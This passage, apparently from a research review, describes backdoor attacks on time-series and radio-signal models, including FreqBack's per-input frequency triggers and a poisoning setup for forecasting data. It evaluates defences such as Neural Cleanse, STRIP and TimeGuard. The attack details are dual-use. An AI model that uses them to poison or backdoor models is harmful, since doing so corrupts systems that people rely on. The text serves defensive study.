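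FreqBack also has an advantage over a stored, fixed trigger because it uses the backdoored network's gradients to optimise a separate trigger for each input at the time of use. Some of its success may therefore come from ordinary adversarial perturbation. The main comparison cannot rule this out because it does not include the same triggers on a cleanly trained network.

The evidence for stealth consists mainly of plots of the altered series and tests of the network. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class in three of 15 backdoored networks, a wrong class in three, and no class in nine. Even when it found the correct class, the attempted repair left an attack success rate of at least 68.7 per cent. As with the wavelet trigger, these tests do not measure how visible the trigger is in the spectrum.

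Heatmaps could help a defender inspect a suspect model that takes I/Q data. If a modulation classifier is unusually sensitive to a band that clean signals leave empty, the defender has reason to look there for a trigger. The calculation would need to treat I and Q as one complex signal. FreqBack transforms each channel separately, but the magnitude spectrum of I alone cannot distinguish a tone above the carrier from one the same distance below it.

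### TimeGuard and a version of FreqBack

In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of FreqBack on forecasting models, which predict the next values of a series instead of choosing a class. This version uses one optimised trigger for all inputs. The attacker poisons 3 per cent of the time points in 30 per cent of the variables, placing the trigger just before false future values that the model learns to predict.

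TimeGuard tries to train only on reliable data. It examines each variable separately, because a trigger in a few variables can be hard to detect among many clean ones. In one test, it trains a second model to predict the past from the future. This tends to be harder for poisoned data, because a backdoor links the trigger to what follows it. In another test, it looks for stretches that are unusually similar to each other, since a working backdoor tends to produce a tight group of poisoned examples. TimeGuard starts with data that pass both tests and gradually admits more, preferring stretches that the model predicts well and that do not closely resemble the remaining suspect data.

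The table gives results for the FreqBack version on the PEMS03 dataset, averaged over three forecasting models. For clean inputs, a lower error is better. For triggered inputs, the error measures the distance from the attacker's chosen forecast, so a higher error means a less successful attack.

| Defence | Error on clean inputs | Distance from the attacker's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.583 | 14.683 |
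| Spectral signatures | 18.765 | 14.027 |
| Fine-pruning | 19.073 | 23.543 |
| PDB, the best earlier defence | 19.512 | 26.014 |
| TimeGuard | 17.628 | 57.759 |

TimeGuard disrupted the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Unlike PDB, it does not need a set of verified clean data. However, even if the defended model's forecast is far from the attacker's, it may still be inaccurate when the trigger has overwritten the latest values.

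In separate tests on two other attacks, detectors that check inputs during use did little better than guessing. On PEMS03, STRIP's AUROC was 0.518 for a fixed random trigger and 0.501 for BackTime, which varies its trigger with the input. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the triggers affecting only some variables. TimeGuard also failed when it no longer treated variables separately.

The defence works against a trigger designed by frequency analysis even though its tests compare values over time. It also offers a way to search I/Q training data, since poisoned recordings that share a fixed trigger may be unusually alike. Random carrier phases would mask this similarity in an ordinary correlation, so the comparison should use the magnitude of a complex correlation, which a constant phase rotation does not change.

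Separate antennas or frequency bands would match the variables in a forecasting dataset more closely than I and Q would, because a phase rotation mixes I and Q. The reverse-prediction test does not apply directly, because a signal classifier predicts labels rather than future values.
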